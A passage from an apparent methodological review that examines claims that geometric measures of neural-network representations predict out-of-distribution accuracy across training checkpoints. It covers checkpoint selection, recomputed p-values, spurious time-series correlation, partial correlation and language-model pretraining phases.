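TopoGeoScore does about half a place better than torsion alone, while GeoScore does three places worse, apparently because it gives curvature equal weight. Dropping curvature from GeoScore would therefore achieve most of TopoGeoScore's improvement over it.

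We can't safely conclude that the learned score (−0.945) is a better predictor than anisotropy (+0.93). Torsion went from −0.88 in the first paper to −0.913 in the second, and curvature from +0.68 to +0.53, so something in the calculation or the test data must have changed. Hazratian and colleagues did not include anisotropy or the feature norm in their comparison.

### Choosing a checkpoint

A correlation describes how well a measure ranks all the checkpoints, but an engineer needs to choose only one. The *selection gap* is the OOD accuracy of the best available checkpoint minus that of the checkpoint a measure selects. Hazratian and Zia report selections for CIFAR-10.1 and Tiny-ImageNet-C. The row for the last checkpoint is derived from their results.

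| Rule | CIFAR: epoch | CIFAR: gap | Tiny-ImageNet-C: epoch | Tiny-ImageNet-C: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best available | 199 | – | 40 | – |
| Torsion | 199 | 0 | 20 | 0.52 points |
| GeoScore | 160 | 3.50 points | 60 | 0.55 points |
| Curvature | 60 | 18.50 points | 60 | 0.55 points |
| Last checkpoint | 199 | 0 | 199 | not reported |

On CIFAR-10.1, selecting a checkpoint by torsion or TopoGeoScore gives the highest accuracy, 89.75%. The best checkpoint is also the last one, so neither measure improves on keeping the final weights. Selecting by curvature does far worse, with an accuracy of 71.25%.

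Hazratian and colleagues name training epoch and in-distribution accuracy as the usual ways to choose a checkpoint, but their CIFAR comparison includes neither. Hazratian and Zia say that torsion and GeoScore do much better than "random or early-epoch selection", but those baselines are easy to beat when accuracy is still rising at the end of the run.

The accuracies may be imprecise. All three in the CIFAR-10.1 comparison are multiples of 0.25 percentage points, as they would be if the researchers scored 400 images. With the full set of about 2,000, accuracies would come in steps of about 0.05 points, and all three would be multiples of 0.25 by chance only about once in 125 times. If the sample was 400, the 95% margin on an accuracy of 89.75% is about 3 points either way. That would not change the conclusion about curvature, but it would make the order of neighbouring checkpoints late in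 training less certain.

Tiny-ImageNet-C is potentially a much better test, because the best checkpoint comes from epoch 40 and keeping the last one would sacrifice accuracy. All three measures select checkpoints with accuracy close to the best, which is 33.01%. Curvature has the strongest correlation at +0.847, followed by GeoScore at −0.832 and torsion at −0.774, whereas on CIFAR torsion has a stronger correlation than curvature.

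Whether a half-point gap is a good result depends on how much accuracy varies across the checkpoints. If it ranges from 20% to 33%, all three measures selected good checkpoints, but if it ranges only from 32% to 33%, almost any checkpoint would have done about as well. Hazratian and Zia give no accuracy for epoch 199 or for an average checkpoint, so the size of the benefit over the default is unknown.

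Torsion's selection on Tiny-ImageNet-C is also puzzling. Hazratian and Zia write that they evaluated the same checkpoints in both experiments and computed every measure from familiar CIFAR-10 images. Each checkpoint should therefore have the same torsion value in both, and the same checkpoint should have the lowest. Instead, the lowest torsion is at epoch 199 in one experiment and epoch 20 in the other, whereas curvature selects epoch 60 both times. The torsion values must differ between the experiments, and the paper doesn't explain why. Without an explanation, the two results can't be read as one measure succeeding on two shifts.

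Hazratian and Zia do not say how they scored a network with ten outputs on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. If they fitted a linear probe, the test involves new classes as well as corruptions, and it would make sense for the best checkpoint to come early, because later checkpoints may have discarded differences that the probe needs. If they mapped the new classes onto the old ones, the early best checkpoint needs another explanation.

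### Does the correlation grow with the severity of the shift?

Hazratian and Zia argue that geometry should matter more under harsher corruption. They suggest that most checkpoints look alike under mild corruption, and that severe corruption reveals which ones have badly organised classes. They report that the correlations of both torsion and curvature grow steadily from severity 1 to 5 on CIFAR-10-C.

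The later paper has the numbers to check this:

| Severity | Torsion | Curvature | TopoGeoScore | Best accuracy | Gap for torsion and TopoGeoScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.904 | +0.516 | −0.956 | 92.54% | 0 |
| 2 | −0.912 | +0.540 | −0.939 | 88.45% | 0.004 points |
| 3 | −0.921 | +0.553 | −0.940 | 84.08% | 0.14 points |
| 4 | −0.934 | +0.558 | −0.925 | 80.18% | 0.20 points |
| 5 | −0.905 | +0.518 | −0.862 | 70.97% | 0.42 points |

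The correlations for torsion and curvature strengthen slightly up to severity 4, then return almost exactly to their starting values. TopoGeoScore is weakest at severity 5, where torsion alone does better. These results do not support the claim of steady growth. The changes for torsion are all small, and its correlation is more naturally read as about −0.9 at every severity.

Torsion has one value per checkpoint, so if selecting by torsion gave epoch 199 for CIFAR-10.1, it should also give epoch 199 at every severity. The gaps in the table's last column, at most 0.42 points, would then also be the gaps for keeping the final weights. The checkpoint selected using curvature is 14.1 points less accurate than the best at severity 1 and 22.3 points less accurate at severity 5.

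Hazratian and colleagues also pool the five severities into 105 pairs of a checkpoint and a severity. TopoGeoScore's correlation in the pool is −0.641, much weaker than at any single severity, mostly because of the pooling. A source-only score has the same value for a checkpoint at all five severities, so it cannot explain why accuracy is lower at severity 5 than at severity 1. In the extreme case where the five ranges of accuracy did not overlap, even a score that ranked the checkpoints perfectly at every severity would have a pooled correlation of only 0.2 in magnitude. The pool also contains only 21 values of the score, each repeated five times, so the 105 pairs are not independent observations of geometry.

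The pool matters because Hazratian and colleagues use it to work out which parts of their training objective are needed. When they removed the *invariance* term, which keeps the score stable under rotation and slight disturbance, the correlation barely changed, but the accuracy of the selected checkpoint fell from 92.54% to 70.55%. They conclude that invariance is critical. But the checkpoint selected by the full score also has an accuracy of exactly 70.55% at severity 5. The variant therefore seems to have selected the severity-5 copy of an equally accurate checkpoint, quite possibly the same one. A checkpoint's five copies have identical scores, so which copy is selected is arbitrary. The 22-point gap seems to come from a change in the images rather than in the network.

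Another variant drops the *separation* term, which requires scrambled data to score worse. Without it, the objective is a sum of squares that is smallest when every weight is zero, so training has no useful target. The weights shrank almost to zero, and the scores of different checkpoints ended up within a few millionths of each other. The pooled correlation was still −0.634, compared with −0.641 for the full score. This suggests that the ranking comes from the ingredients, mainly torsion, and that learning the weights adds little. Dropping the topological defect score weakened the correlation more, to −0.588, which is weaker than the −0.629 of torsion alone in the same pool.

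### Six checkpoints of a ConvNeXt

A second run gives some indication of whether the signs hold for another network. Hazratian and colleagues took ConvNeXt-T, a more modern convolutional network pretrained on other images, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. They kept six checkpoints and tested them on CIFAR-10.1 and the similar CIFAR-10.2.

They report that most measures correlate strongly with accuracy, with the same sign on both test sets. "Spectral and structural" measures correlate positively, and several measures from persistent homology correlate negatively. The negative sign for persistent homology agrees with the H₀ lifetime on ResNet-18. The positive sign for spectral measures agrees with the heat trace, but torsion is also a spectral measure, and its correlation on ResNet-18 was negative. If "spectral and structural" includes torsion, lower torsion went with *worse* accuracy in this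 run. Their summary gives no separate coefficient for torsion, so the result can't confirm the ResNet-18 finding. A reversal would have precedent, since torsion correlates with accuracy at +0.90 across five public ConvNeXt models tested on ImageNet-C.

With only six checkpoints, a Spearman correlation must be at least 0.886 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, and the researchers looked at many measures, so some could reach that level by chance. The results for CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 agree, but both comparisons use the same geometric values, so the agreement may only mean that the two test sets, which are alike by design, rank the six checkpoints similarly. Hazratian and colleagues instead take it as a sign that geometry reflects a model's intrinsic quality.

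### Can the printed torsion values be right?

Hazratian and Zia tested whether their choices mattered by computing the measures with different numbers of neighbours, k. For one layer, they report torsion values of −235.4 at k = 5, 498.7 at k = 10 and 1002.2 at k = 15. The formula they state cannot produce values as large as the last two.

Torsion is the sum of the logarithms of the non-zero eigenvalues of the *normalised* Laplacian. Wildstrom, in *Introducing Spectral Graph Theory*, defines this matrix with a 1 in every position on the diagonal. A matrix's eigenvalues add up to the sum of its diagonal, so for a connected graph of m images they add up to m. One eigenvalue is zero, and the other m − 1 have an average of m / (m − 1). For a given sum, a product is largest when all its factors are equal, and therefore

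torsion ≤ (m − 1) · log(m / (m − 1)) < 1

A linked pair reaches this limit at log 2 ≈ 0.69, and an equally weighted triangle reaches it at 0.81. The torsion of a graph in several pieces is the sum of the torsions of its pieces, so it is always smaller than the number of pieces with at least two images. A value of 498.7 would require at least 499 such pieces in the average class, and 1002.2 would require at least 1,003.

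The heat traces in the same table rule this out. The heat trace at t = 0.1 is the sum of exp(−0.1λ) over the eigenvalues λ, one per image. The average eigenvalue is at most 1 and the exponential curve is convex, so the sum is at least 0.905 times the number of images. The printed heat trace at k = 15 is 245.0, which allows at most 271 images per class. That many images could form at most 135 pieces, which limits the total torsion to about 94. Even adding up all ten classes, instead of averaging them as the paper describes, would raise the limit only to about 938.

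So the printed values can't come from the stated formula applied to the graphs behind the heat traces. The calculation may have used the unnormalised Laplacian, D − W, whose diagonal contains the degrees instead of ones. Its eigenvalues grow as each image gets more links, so values in the hundreds that increase with k would be unsurprising. Hazratian and colleagues prove that for a connected graph the product of this Laplacian's non-zero eigenvalues is the number of images times the weighted number of spanning trees, with no correction for degree. Low torsion would then largely mean that a class has few or weak links.

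If the correlations in both papers come from the same code, they could still be real, but they would be about a different property from the one the papers describe. The papers don't give enough detail to tell. The comparison of k values doesn't settle this either, because it lists the values of the measures and not their correlations with accuracy. For the same reason, it doesn't support the claim that the order of the checkpoints stays the same for different k.

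### The p-values

A p-value is the probability of finding a correlation at least as strong as the observed one if the two quantities were unrelated. It depends only on the correlation and the number of checkpoints, so a reader can recompute it.

| Measure | ρ | Printed p-value | p-value for 21 checkpoints | Checkpoints needed for the printed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anisotropy | +0.93 | 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | about 33 |
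| Feature norm | −0.91 | 7.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | about 39 |
| Torsion | −0.88 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | about 45 |
| Heat trace | +0.84 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 21 |

The p-value for the heat trace is consistent with a run of 21 checkpoints. The other three p-values are far too small, and no single number of checkpoints would make all four correct. The p-values for the correlations of −0.91 and −0.88 are also lower than the one for the stronger correlation of +0.93, which is impossible if all three come from the same checkpoints. For comparison, the later paper by Hazratian and colleagues reports a p-value of 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ for a correlation of −0.881 with 21 checkpoints. That paper also has smaller errors. Its p-value for GeoScore on CIFAR-10.1 should be about 5 × 10⁻³, not 5 × 10⁻⁴, and its p-value for curvature in the pool of 105 is too small by a factor of 100.

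These errors do not change the correlations. If the 21 checkpoints were independent, a correlation of −0.88 would be overwhelming evidence of an association even with the correct p-value. But each checkpoint starts from the weights of the one before, and any two quantities that drift steadily during training will correlate strongly, even if they are unrelated. Hazratian and colleagues acknowledge this for a different dataset, OGBN-Arxiv, where they control for training epoch and in-distribution accuracy, but they report no such control for CIFAR-10.

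## Training progress as a confounder

A *confounder* is a third variable that influences both of the quantities in a correlation. Across the checkpoints of one run, training progress is the obvious candidate. As training continues, the network usually becomes more accurate on both familiar and shifted images, and the lengths, directions and grouping of its representations also change. Even the epoch number, which can be read without computing any representations, will therefore usually correlate strongly with OOD accuracy.

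### Nonsense correlations

Yule (1926) described this problem in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, which compares the share of English marriages that took place in the Church of England with the English death rate from 1866 to 1911. Both fell, and their correlation was +0.9512. Yule considered this correlation nonsense, although it is more than six standard errors from zero by the usual formula, which gives a standard error of 0.147 for 46 pairs of unrelated values.

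Yule found the common explanation, that both quantities depend on time, unsatisfying because time is not itself a cause of anything. He pointed instead to the formula's assumption that every observation is an independent draw. In a smooth series, each value is close to the one before. Yule tested this with unrelated series built from random numbers, using samples of ten points. If the ten values are independent, a correlation beyond ±0.8 should occur about 0.5% of the time. It occurred about 12% of the time with running totals of random numbers (random walks), and 58% of the time with running totals of those totals, which are smoother still.

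Longer series don't solve this problem. Ernst, Shepp and Wyner proved in *Yule's "Nonsense Correlation" Solved!* that the standard deviation of the correlation between two independent random walks approaches a value of nearly 0.5 as the number of steps grows. In their simulation with 10,000 steps, the middle 95% of correlations ran from −0.83 to +0.83.

Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, showed that standard significance tests can often indicate a relationship between unrelated series that drift over time. They generated 100 pairs of independent random walks, each 50 steps long, and regressed one walk in each pair on the other. A standard test at the 5% level gave a significant result for about three-quarters of the pairs. When they used the changes from step to step instead of the values, a similar test gave a false positive only 8% of the time.

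Economists have disputed how much harm this does in practice. McCallum, in *Is the Spurious Regression Problem Spurious?*, points out that such regressions usually leave errors with an obvious pattern over time, which a careful researcher would notice and correct for. In McCallum's simulations, this correction brings the rate of false findings close to what it should be. The defence is fair for regressions, but researchers who report only a rank correlation and its p-value can't make the same check because there are no regression errors to inspect.

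Ernst and colleagues also distinguish nonsense correlations, where two series wander independently, from spurious ones, where a third series drives both. A training run can produce either, but repeating the run with new random seeds exposes only the nonsense kind, because two quantities that wandered together by chance will probably not do so again. If training pushes both quantities upwards, they will rise together in every run, and the correlation will replicate without providing evidence about robustness.

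### Partial correlation

*Partial correlation* removes the part of a correlation that a third variable accounts for. As Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*, one predicts each quantity from the third variable by regression and then correlates the two sets of errors, or residuals. For a measure x, accuracy y and epoch z, with straight-line regressions, this comes to

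r(x,y | z) = (r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

Suppose the measure correlates with epoch at 0.98 and accuracy correlates with epoch at 0.97. If epoch were the only link between the measure and accuracy, their marginal correlation would be 0.98 × 0.97 ≈ 0.951. The denominator of their partial correlation, controlling for epoch, is √(0.0396 × 0.0591) ≈ 0.0484.

| Marginal correlation | Numerator | Partial correlation |
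|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | +0.0094 | +0.19 |
| 0.951 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.94 | −0.0106 | −0.22 |

So marginal correlations of 0.96 and 0.94, though nearly equal, correspond to partial correlations of opposite sign. In this example, the marginal correlation cannot fall below 0.90 even if the residuals are perfectly negatively correlated. A reader who sees only the 0.94 therefore learns almost nothing about whether the measure is useful beyond the epoch number.

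The same formula applies to Spearman's ρ, which uses ranks. The rank version is undefined if a measure rises at every checkpoint, because r_xz is then 1 and the denominator is zero. Such a measure puts the checkpoints in the same order as their epochs, so there is no separate ranking to test.

Nobody has published the correlations with epoch needed to apply the formula to the CIFAR-10 run. If torsion and accuracy each had a correlation with epoch of magnitude 0.95, controlling for epoch would shrink the correlation between torsion and accuracy from −0.91 to about −0.11.

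### What control did on OGBN-Arxiv

Hazratian and colleagues do report such controls for one dataset, OGBN-Arxiv. It is a network of computer-science papers linked by citations, and the task is to predict each paper's subject. The test papers come from later years than the training papers, which creates the distribution shift. The researchers trained a graph convolutional network, which combines each paper's features with those of its neighbours. They used two random seeds and saved 21 checkpoints per seed. They computed the measures from the training papers alone, then controlled for epoch, for validation accuracy (the in-distribution accuracy here), and for both together.

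For each family, the table gives the measure with the strongest correlation after both controls. The Hodge measure is related to torsion and uses a graph's links and triangles. The H₀ measure describes clusters, and the H₁ measure counts loops.

| Measure | Marginal ρ | Control for epoch | Control for validation accuracy | Control for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat trace (t = 3) | +0.05 | +0.21 | +0.30 | +0.32 |
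| Hodge log-determinant | −0.55 | −0.28 | −0.36 | −0.40 |
| Persistent homology, H₀ | +0.96 | −0.21 | −0.28 | −0.29 |
| Persistent homology, H₁ | +0.94 | +0.21 | +0.22 | +0.37 |

Before controlling for epoch and validation accuracy, the two persistent-homology measures have similar correlations with accuracy on the later papers, at +0.96 and +0.94. After controlling for both, the correlation is −0.29 for the H₀ measure and +0.37 for the other. Later checkpoints have higher H₀ values and higher accuracy, but among checkpoints with a similar epoch and validation accuracy, a higher H₀ value goes with slightly lower accuracy on the later papers.

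Hazratian and colleagues attribute the large marginal correlations to training progress. For a single seed, where several measures reach 0.97 to 0.98, they write that the results "primarily reflect shared temporal dynamics". They think persistent homology retains the most stable signal once training progress is controlled for, though they present this as evidence about the family as a whole and not as proof that it is the best choice for graphs. They also find that adding the validation papers to the calculation changes no value in the last column by more than 0.01.

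Their first conclusion is well supported and the third is harmless. The table supports the second less clearly. The Hodge measure keeps a stronger correlation than either persistent-homology measure, and the two persistent-homology measures end up with opposite signs. The opposite signs need not be a contradiction, because clusters and loops are different things, but they make "one signal" an odd description.

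None of the four remaining correlations is strong evidence either. With 21 independent checkpoints and two controls, a partial correlation must reach about 0.46 in magnitude to be significant at the 5% level, and none does. If the coefficients pool both seeds, the threshold for 42 independent checkpoints is about 0.31, and three of the four would pass it. But the checkpoints are not independent, and each correlation is the strongest of its family, so some would be large by chance.

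The remaining effect would also be small in practice. If epoch alone correlates with accuracy at 0.97, as in the worked example, it accounts for 94% of the variance in the accuracy ranks. A partial correlation of 0.37 then accounts for 14% of the variance the controls leave unexplained, which is less than 1% of the total.

Controlling for training progress can also strengthen a correlation, as it does for the heat trace. Before the control, the heat trace barely correlates with accuracy, apparently because it does not follow the upward trend in accuracy. Removing that trend leaves much less variation in accuracy, so the same weak association accounts for a larger share of it.

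### How many checkpoints are 21 checkpoints?

*Autocorrelation* is the correlation of a series with its own earlier values, and the lag-one correlation compares each value with the one just before it. Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, describe how autocorrelation distorts the standard error of a correlation in brain-imaging data, where the problem is severe. One common correction replaces the number of observations with a smaller *effective sample size*. *A global survey of diurnal offshore propagation of rainfall*, a climate study, uses the formula

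N = n · (1 − r₁r₂) / (1 + r₁r₂)

where n is the number of observations and r₁ and r₂ are the lag-one correlations of the two series. With 21 checkpoints and a lag-one correlation of 0.9 in both series, N = 21 × 0.19 / 1.81 ≈ 2.2.

| Lag-one correlation in both series | Effective size of 21 checkpoints |
|---|---|
| 0 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 12.6 |
| 0.7 | 7.2 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 |

Two points always lie on a straight line, so a correlation across two points is +1 or −1 whatever the quantities are. Unrelated series can also correlate strongly across 20 points. Granger and Newbold give an average squared correlation of 0.47 when each series has a lag-one correlation of 0.9, compared with about 0.05 when the values in each series are independent.

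A lag-one correlation of 0.9 is a plausible assumption. For a quantity that rises by the same amount at each of 21 checkpoints, the usual estimate is 0.86, which gives an effective sample size of about 3. The formula assumes that both series fluctuate around a fixed level, which training runs don't, so 2.2 and 3 are only rough estimates. They still show that the p-values of 10⁻⁷ and below in this literature have no sound basis.

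Saving checkpoints more often doesn't increase the effective sample size. If the run above had saved one every five epochs instead of every ten, there would be 41 checkpoints, but neighbouring checkpoints would be more alike, with a lag-one correlation of √0.9 ≈ 0.95, so the effective size would still be 2.2.

The same caution applies to language models. *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (2025) reports correlations of 0.90 and 0.95 between a measure of spread and benchmark scores across 30 checkpoints of one model, with p-values below 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻¹⁵. It presents this as a check that the relationship isn't an artefact of small samples. But the p-values are calculated as if the checkpoints were independent. If their lag-one correlation were 0.9, the 30 checkpoints would be equivalent to about three independent observations.

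### Counting a checkpoint five times

The pooled CIFAR-10-C analysis also inflates the sample size, because its N = 105 counts each of 21 checkpoints five times, once per severity. A checkpoint's five accuracies are not independent, because they come from testing the same network on altered copies of the same photographs. A checkpoint that is unusually good at severity 2 will very likely be good at severity 3.

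Hazratian and colleagues report a p-value of 1.8 × 10⁻¹³ for TopoGeoScore's pooled correlation of −0.641. The same coefficient from 21 independent pairs would have a p-value of about 0.002, and autocorrelation would weaken the evidence further.

A simple fix is to average each checkpoint's accuracy over the five severities and correlate the 21 averages with the 21 scores. The resulting coefficient would probably be close to the coefficients for the individual severities, which are all far stronger than the pooled one.

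### Detrending and differencing

Partial correlation as described above removes a straight line. Training curves are seldom straight: most quantities change quickly at first and then level off. Take an invented run in which a measure and accuracy have nothing in common except that both slow down:

| Checkpoint | Measure | Gain in accuracy since the first checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
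| 2 | 8 | 27 points |
| 3 | 12 | 36 points |
| 4 | 14 | 39 points |
| 5 | 15 | 40 points |

The marginal Pearson correlation is 0.99. Subtracting the best-fit line from each column leaves residuals that still correlate at 0.99, because both curves bend the same way.

*Differencing* means correlating the changes between neighbouring checkpoints instead of the values. Granger and Newbold recommended it for strongly autocorrelated series. They cite a regression of British consumption on spending and the money supply that had an adjusted R² of 0.99 in values and −0.03 in changes. Differencing does not help in the invented run, where the changes are 8, 4, 2, 1 in one series and 27, 9, 3, 1 in the other, and also correlate at 0.99. It removes a steady drift, but training gradually slows, so the changes themselves still follow a trend.

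Differencing can also hide a real relationship. Late in training, accuracy may change by only a few tenths of a point between checkpoints, and much of that change is noise from the finite test set. Granger and Newbold did not regard differencing as a universal solution, and suggested analysing both values and changes.

*Why Does Train–Validation Separation Emerge?* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice matters on real training curves. The researchers fine-tuned three language models on six tasks, five times each, for a total of 90 runs. They measured how much gradients differ between individual training examples and compared this with the gap between training and validation accuracy. Although the study didn't measure representations or OOD accuracy, its method can be used for both. The researchers computed a correlation within each run and then treated runs, not checkpoints,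 as the independent observations.

| Treatment of the trend | Mean correlation | Runs with a positive correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.841 | 90 of 90 |
| Subtract a straight line | 0.772 | 89 of 90 |
| Subtract a quadratic curve | 0.468 | 82 of 90 |
| Subtract a logarithmic curve | 0.435 | 79 of 90 |
| Use changes over one epoch | 0.587 | 85 of 90 |

Subtracting a straight line hardly changes the correlation, but subtracting a curve roughly halves it. The abstract gives the figure for the straight line, the most lenient control. Even under the strictest control, the correlation is still positive in 79 of 90 runs, far more than chance would produce. This is much better evidence than a single run can provide, though a more flexible curve might remove more of the correlation.

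Researchers can control for in-distribution accuracy instead of epoch. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested them on seven OOD datasets throughout training. For each dataset, they predicted OOD accuracy from in-distribution accuracy, using both a straight line and a flexible curve. They then correlated the residuals between datasets and found no general pattern. The residuals for the same two datasets could correlate positively for one model and negatively for another.

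That study doesn't use geometric measures, but its results limit what such measures could predict. A measure computed only from source data has one value per checkpoint. If the residuals for two test sets correlate at −0.5, the highest correlation the measure can have with both sets at once is √((1 − 0.5)/2) = 0.5. Controlling for a shared trend can therefore reveal a conflict between shifts that the trend had hidden.

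### Many seeds at the same epoch

The cleanest way to control for training progress is to hold it constant, for example by training many networks and correlating the geometric measure with out-of-distribution accuracy across their epoch 100 checkpoints. This requires no assumption about the shape of the trend over training, and each network is a separate observation.

*In Search of Probeable Generalization Measures* (2021) takes this approach with measures computed from a network's weights. It recomputes the correlation across models at successive epochs and finds that it comes close to 1 for some measures. The correlations with test accuracy level off after about 10 epochs, and those with the gap between training and test accuracy level off after about 40.

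*Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) uses a similar design, and suggests that a measure may predict accuracy for only part of training. It follows 20 randomly initialised networks that develop an artificial language, and fits a new regression in each sliding window of 100 epochs. The regularity of the language predicts accuracy well early in training, but the effect fades once the languages are regular enough to generalise. A correlation over the whole run could therefore come mostly from early checkpoints, which nobody would deploy. The results are also almost identical for in-distribution and OOD accuracy, so regularity appears to track general competence.

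The main drawback of comparing networks at the same epoch is that it requires many of them. Two seeds, as on OGBN-Arxiv, give only two points at each epoch. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation at the 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 20 networks if the correlation is 0.6 and about 55 if it is 0.37. Collections of roughly this size exist, including the fifty ResNet-50 networks of D'Amour and colleagues.

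When networks also differ in their training settings, those settings become confounders in place of epoch. Tan and colleagues trained networks with 36 combinations of learning rate (the size of each training step) and batch size (the number of examples per step). They studied a fractal dimension of the path that the weights follow at the end of training. For one network on CIFAR-10, one version of this dimension had a correlation of 0.85 with the gap between training and test accuracy. But the ratio of learning rate to batch size, which they chose before training, had a correlation of −0.98 with the gap. When they controlled for learning rate at fixed batch sizes, it could explain the correlation between the dimension and the gap in most cases.

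### When control hides a real effect

There is a serious reply to all this. Perhaps training makes networks robust *by* improving their geometry. The shared trend is then the effect that researchers are looking for, and taking it out would be a mistake. Whether this is right depends on the causal arrangement, and a diagram helps:

training progress → geometry → OOD accuracy

training progress → OOD accuracy (by other routes)

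*The curse of dimensionality*, a study of childhood diarrhoea in Kenya, discusses a diagram of this shape. Estimating the effect of the middle variable requires controlling for the first, because the first influences both of the others. Controlling for the middle variable would be a mistake when estimating the total effect of the first, because part of that effect passes through it. Here we want the effect of geometry, the middle variable, so it is correct in principle to hold epoch, the first variable, fixed, and doing so doesn't block the arrow from geometry to accuracy.

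Controlling for epoch leaves very little variation to work with. Suppose training affects accuracy only through geometry, geometry correlates with epoch at 0.98, and accuracy correlates with geometry at 0.97. The partial correlation between geometry and accuracy, given epoch, is then +0.62. We would expect zero if geometry had no effect, so in this ideal case controlling for epoch does not hide the effect.

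The measure may capture geometry imperfectly, because it uses only 100 images per class or because the formula is a rough proxy. If it correlates with the true geometry at 0.95, the partial correlation drops to +0.32. With 21 independent checkpoints and one control variable, a partial correlation must reach 0.44 to be significant. A study of one run could therefore easily find no significant correlation after control, even if geometry alone drove OOD accuracy. This is the strongest point in favour of the reply, and it means that the small partial correlations on OGBN-Arxiv do not show that geometry is irrelevant.

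The reply can also be tested by holding *geometry* fixed. If training affects accuracy only through geometry, epoch should then have no correlation with accuracy. Researchers who save checkpoints already have the data to test this. Measurement error complicates this test too, because controlling for an imperfect measure of geometry removes only part of the correlation. But a measure that left the correlation almost intact would be a poor candidate for the mechanism.

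Controlling for validation accuracy is riskier, because geometry may influence it. If well-separated classes improve accuracy on both familiar and shifted data, holding validation accuracy fixed removes much of that benefit from the estimate. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) calls this *over-control bias*. It occurs when the control lies on the path from cause to outcome, and to some extent when the control is a consequence of something on that path.

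The bias can also make an effect look larger or change its sign. *Not always towards the null*, an article on the same problem in medical research, lists several ways unsuitable controls can introduce bias, including controlling for a common effect of two variables. Imagine that a network can reach 90% validation accuracy either through well-organised classes or by relying on backgrounds. Among checkpoints at exactly 90%, those with worse geometry must rely more on backgrounds. Even if good geometry has no effect of its own, it will look helpful under a shift that changes the backgrounds and harmful under one that leaves them alone. The control itself could therefore cause a change of sign like that of the H₀ measure, although that measure's sign had already changed when epoch was the only control.

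These objections concern what causes robustness. An engineer who only wants to choose a checkpoint doesn't need to know the causal structure. The engineer already has the epoch and the validation accuracy, so a geometric measure is worth computing only if it improves on predictions from those two numbers.

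## Language-model checkpoints during pretraining and fine-tuning

In the image studies, many measures drifted in one direction during training, so they were hard to separate from the epoch number. Language models offer a better test because developers have published long series of checkpoints for several of them, and at least one geometric measure changes direction during training.

During *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. Fine-tuning then trains it on a smaller set of examples. Most studies of checkpoints from these stages report *downstream performance*, meaning scores on standard benchmarks. This differs from OOD accuracy because a benchmark score usually has no matching score on data like the training data, so it doesn't show how well accuracy holds up under a shift.

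### Collapse, expansion and compression

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, tracked RankMe and α-ReQ during the pretraining of Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and OLMo-2 models with 1 or 7 billion. They ran 15,000 passages of web text through each checkpoint and recorded the last layer's representation of the final token. They computed RankMe from each eigenvalue's share of the total, whereas Garrido and colleagues used singular values. Eigenvalues of 4, 1, 1 and 0 therefore give a RankMe of 2.38 instead of 2.83, so values from the two papers are not comparable.

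The training loss fell almost steadily, but the geometry went through three phases:

| Phase | RankMe | Reported behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse, while the learning rate ramps up | Falls quickly | Repetitive text, such as "the table was a large, large, and large" |
| Expansion | Rises two- to threefold | Agreement with short-phrase statistics climbs to its peak; SciQ accuracy rises |
| Compression | Falls | That agreement levels off or dips; SciQ accuracy keeps rising; TriviaQA accuracy makes most of its gains |

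SciQ contains multiple-choice science questions, and TriviaQA contains factual questions. For the short-phrase statistics, Li and colleagues built a predictor that finds the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in the training text and counts which tokens followed it there. They correlated the predictor's probabilities with the language model's. On TriviaQA, about 89% of those runs were five tokens or shorter, so a high correlation means the model has learned which tokens tend to follow short phrases.

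They also correlated both measures with SciQ accuracy across checkpoints:

| Model | RankMe | α-ReQ |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | −0.76 | +0.81 |
| Pythia 1.4B | −0.71 | +0.67 |
| Pythia 2.8B | −0.64 | +0.69 |
| Pythia 6.9B | −0.89 | +0.84 |
| Pythia 12B | −0.84 | +0.84 |
| OLMo-2 1B | −0.62 | +0.54 |

More compact representations went with higher SciQ accuracy in all six models. But accuracy also rose during the expansion phase, when RankMe was rising, so the correlation in that phase must have been positive. The sign of the correlation over a whole run depends on how many checkpoints come from each phase. Suppose accuracy rises at every checkpoint while RankMe takes the values 20, 60, 100, 80, 70 and 50. Spearman's ρ is +1 over the first three checkpoints, −1 from the third onwards and +0.20 overall. Adding two later checkpoints with RankMe values of 40 and 30 would change the overall figure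 to −0.19.

Researchers have a lot of freedom in choosing which checkpoints to analyze. Pythia's developers released 154 checkpoints per model, densely spaced at first and then every 1,000 steps, according to *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026). Judging by their reported p-values, Li and colleagues used about 20 per Pythia model.

### What a turning point can test

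A measure that rises and then falls is easier to prove wrong than one that only drifts upwards, because it cannot match a steadily rising curve. If it tracks an ability, that ability should turn, stall or speed up at about the same time, which a steady upward trend would not produce.

RankMe fails to predict accuracy on SciQ, which improves both before and after RankMe starts to fall. It does better on TriviaQA, where accuracy jumps at about the point where RankMe starts to fall and agreement with short-phrase statistics stops growing. Li and colleagues suggest that the models learn short-range patterns during expansion and longer-range ones during compression. This is a reasonable interpretation, but it rests on a small number of changes that happen at about the same time.

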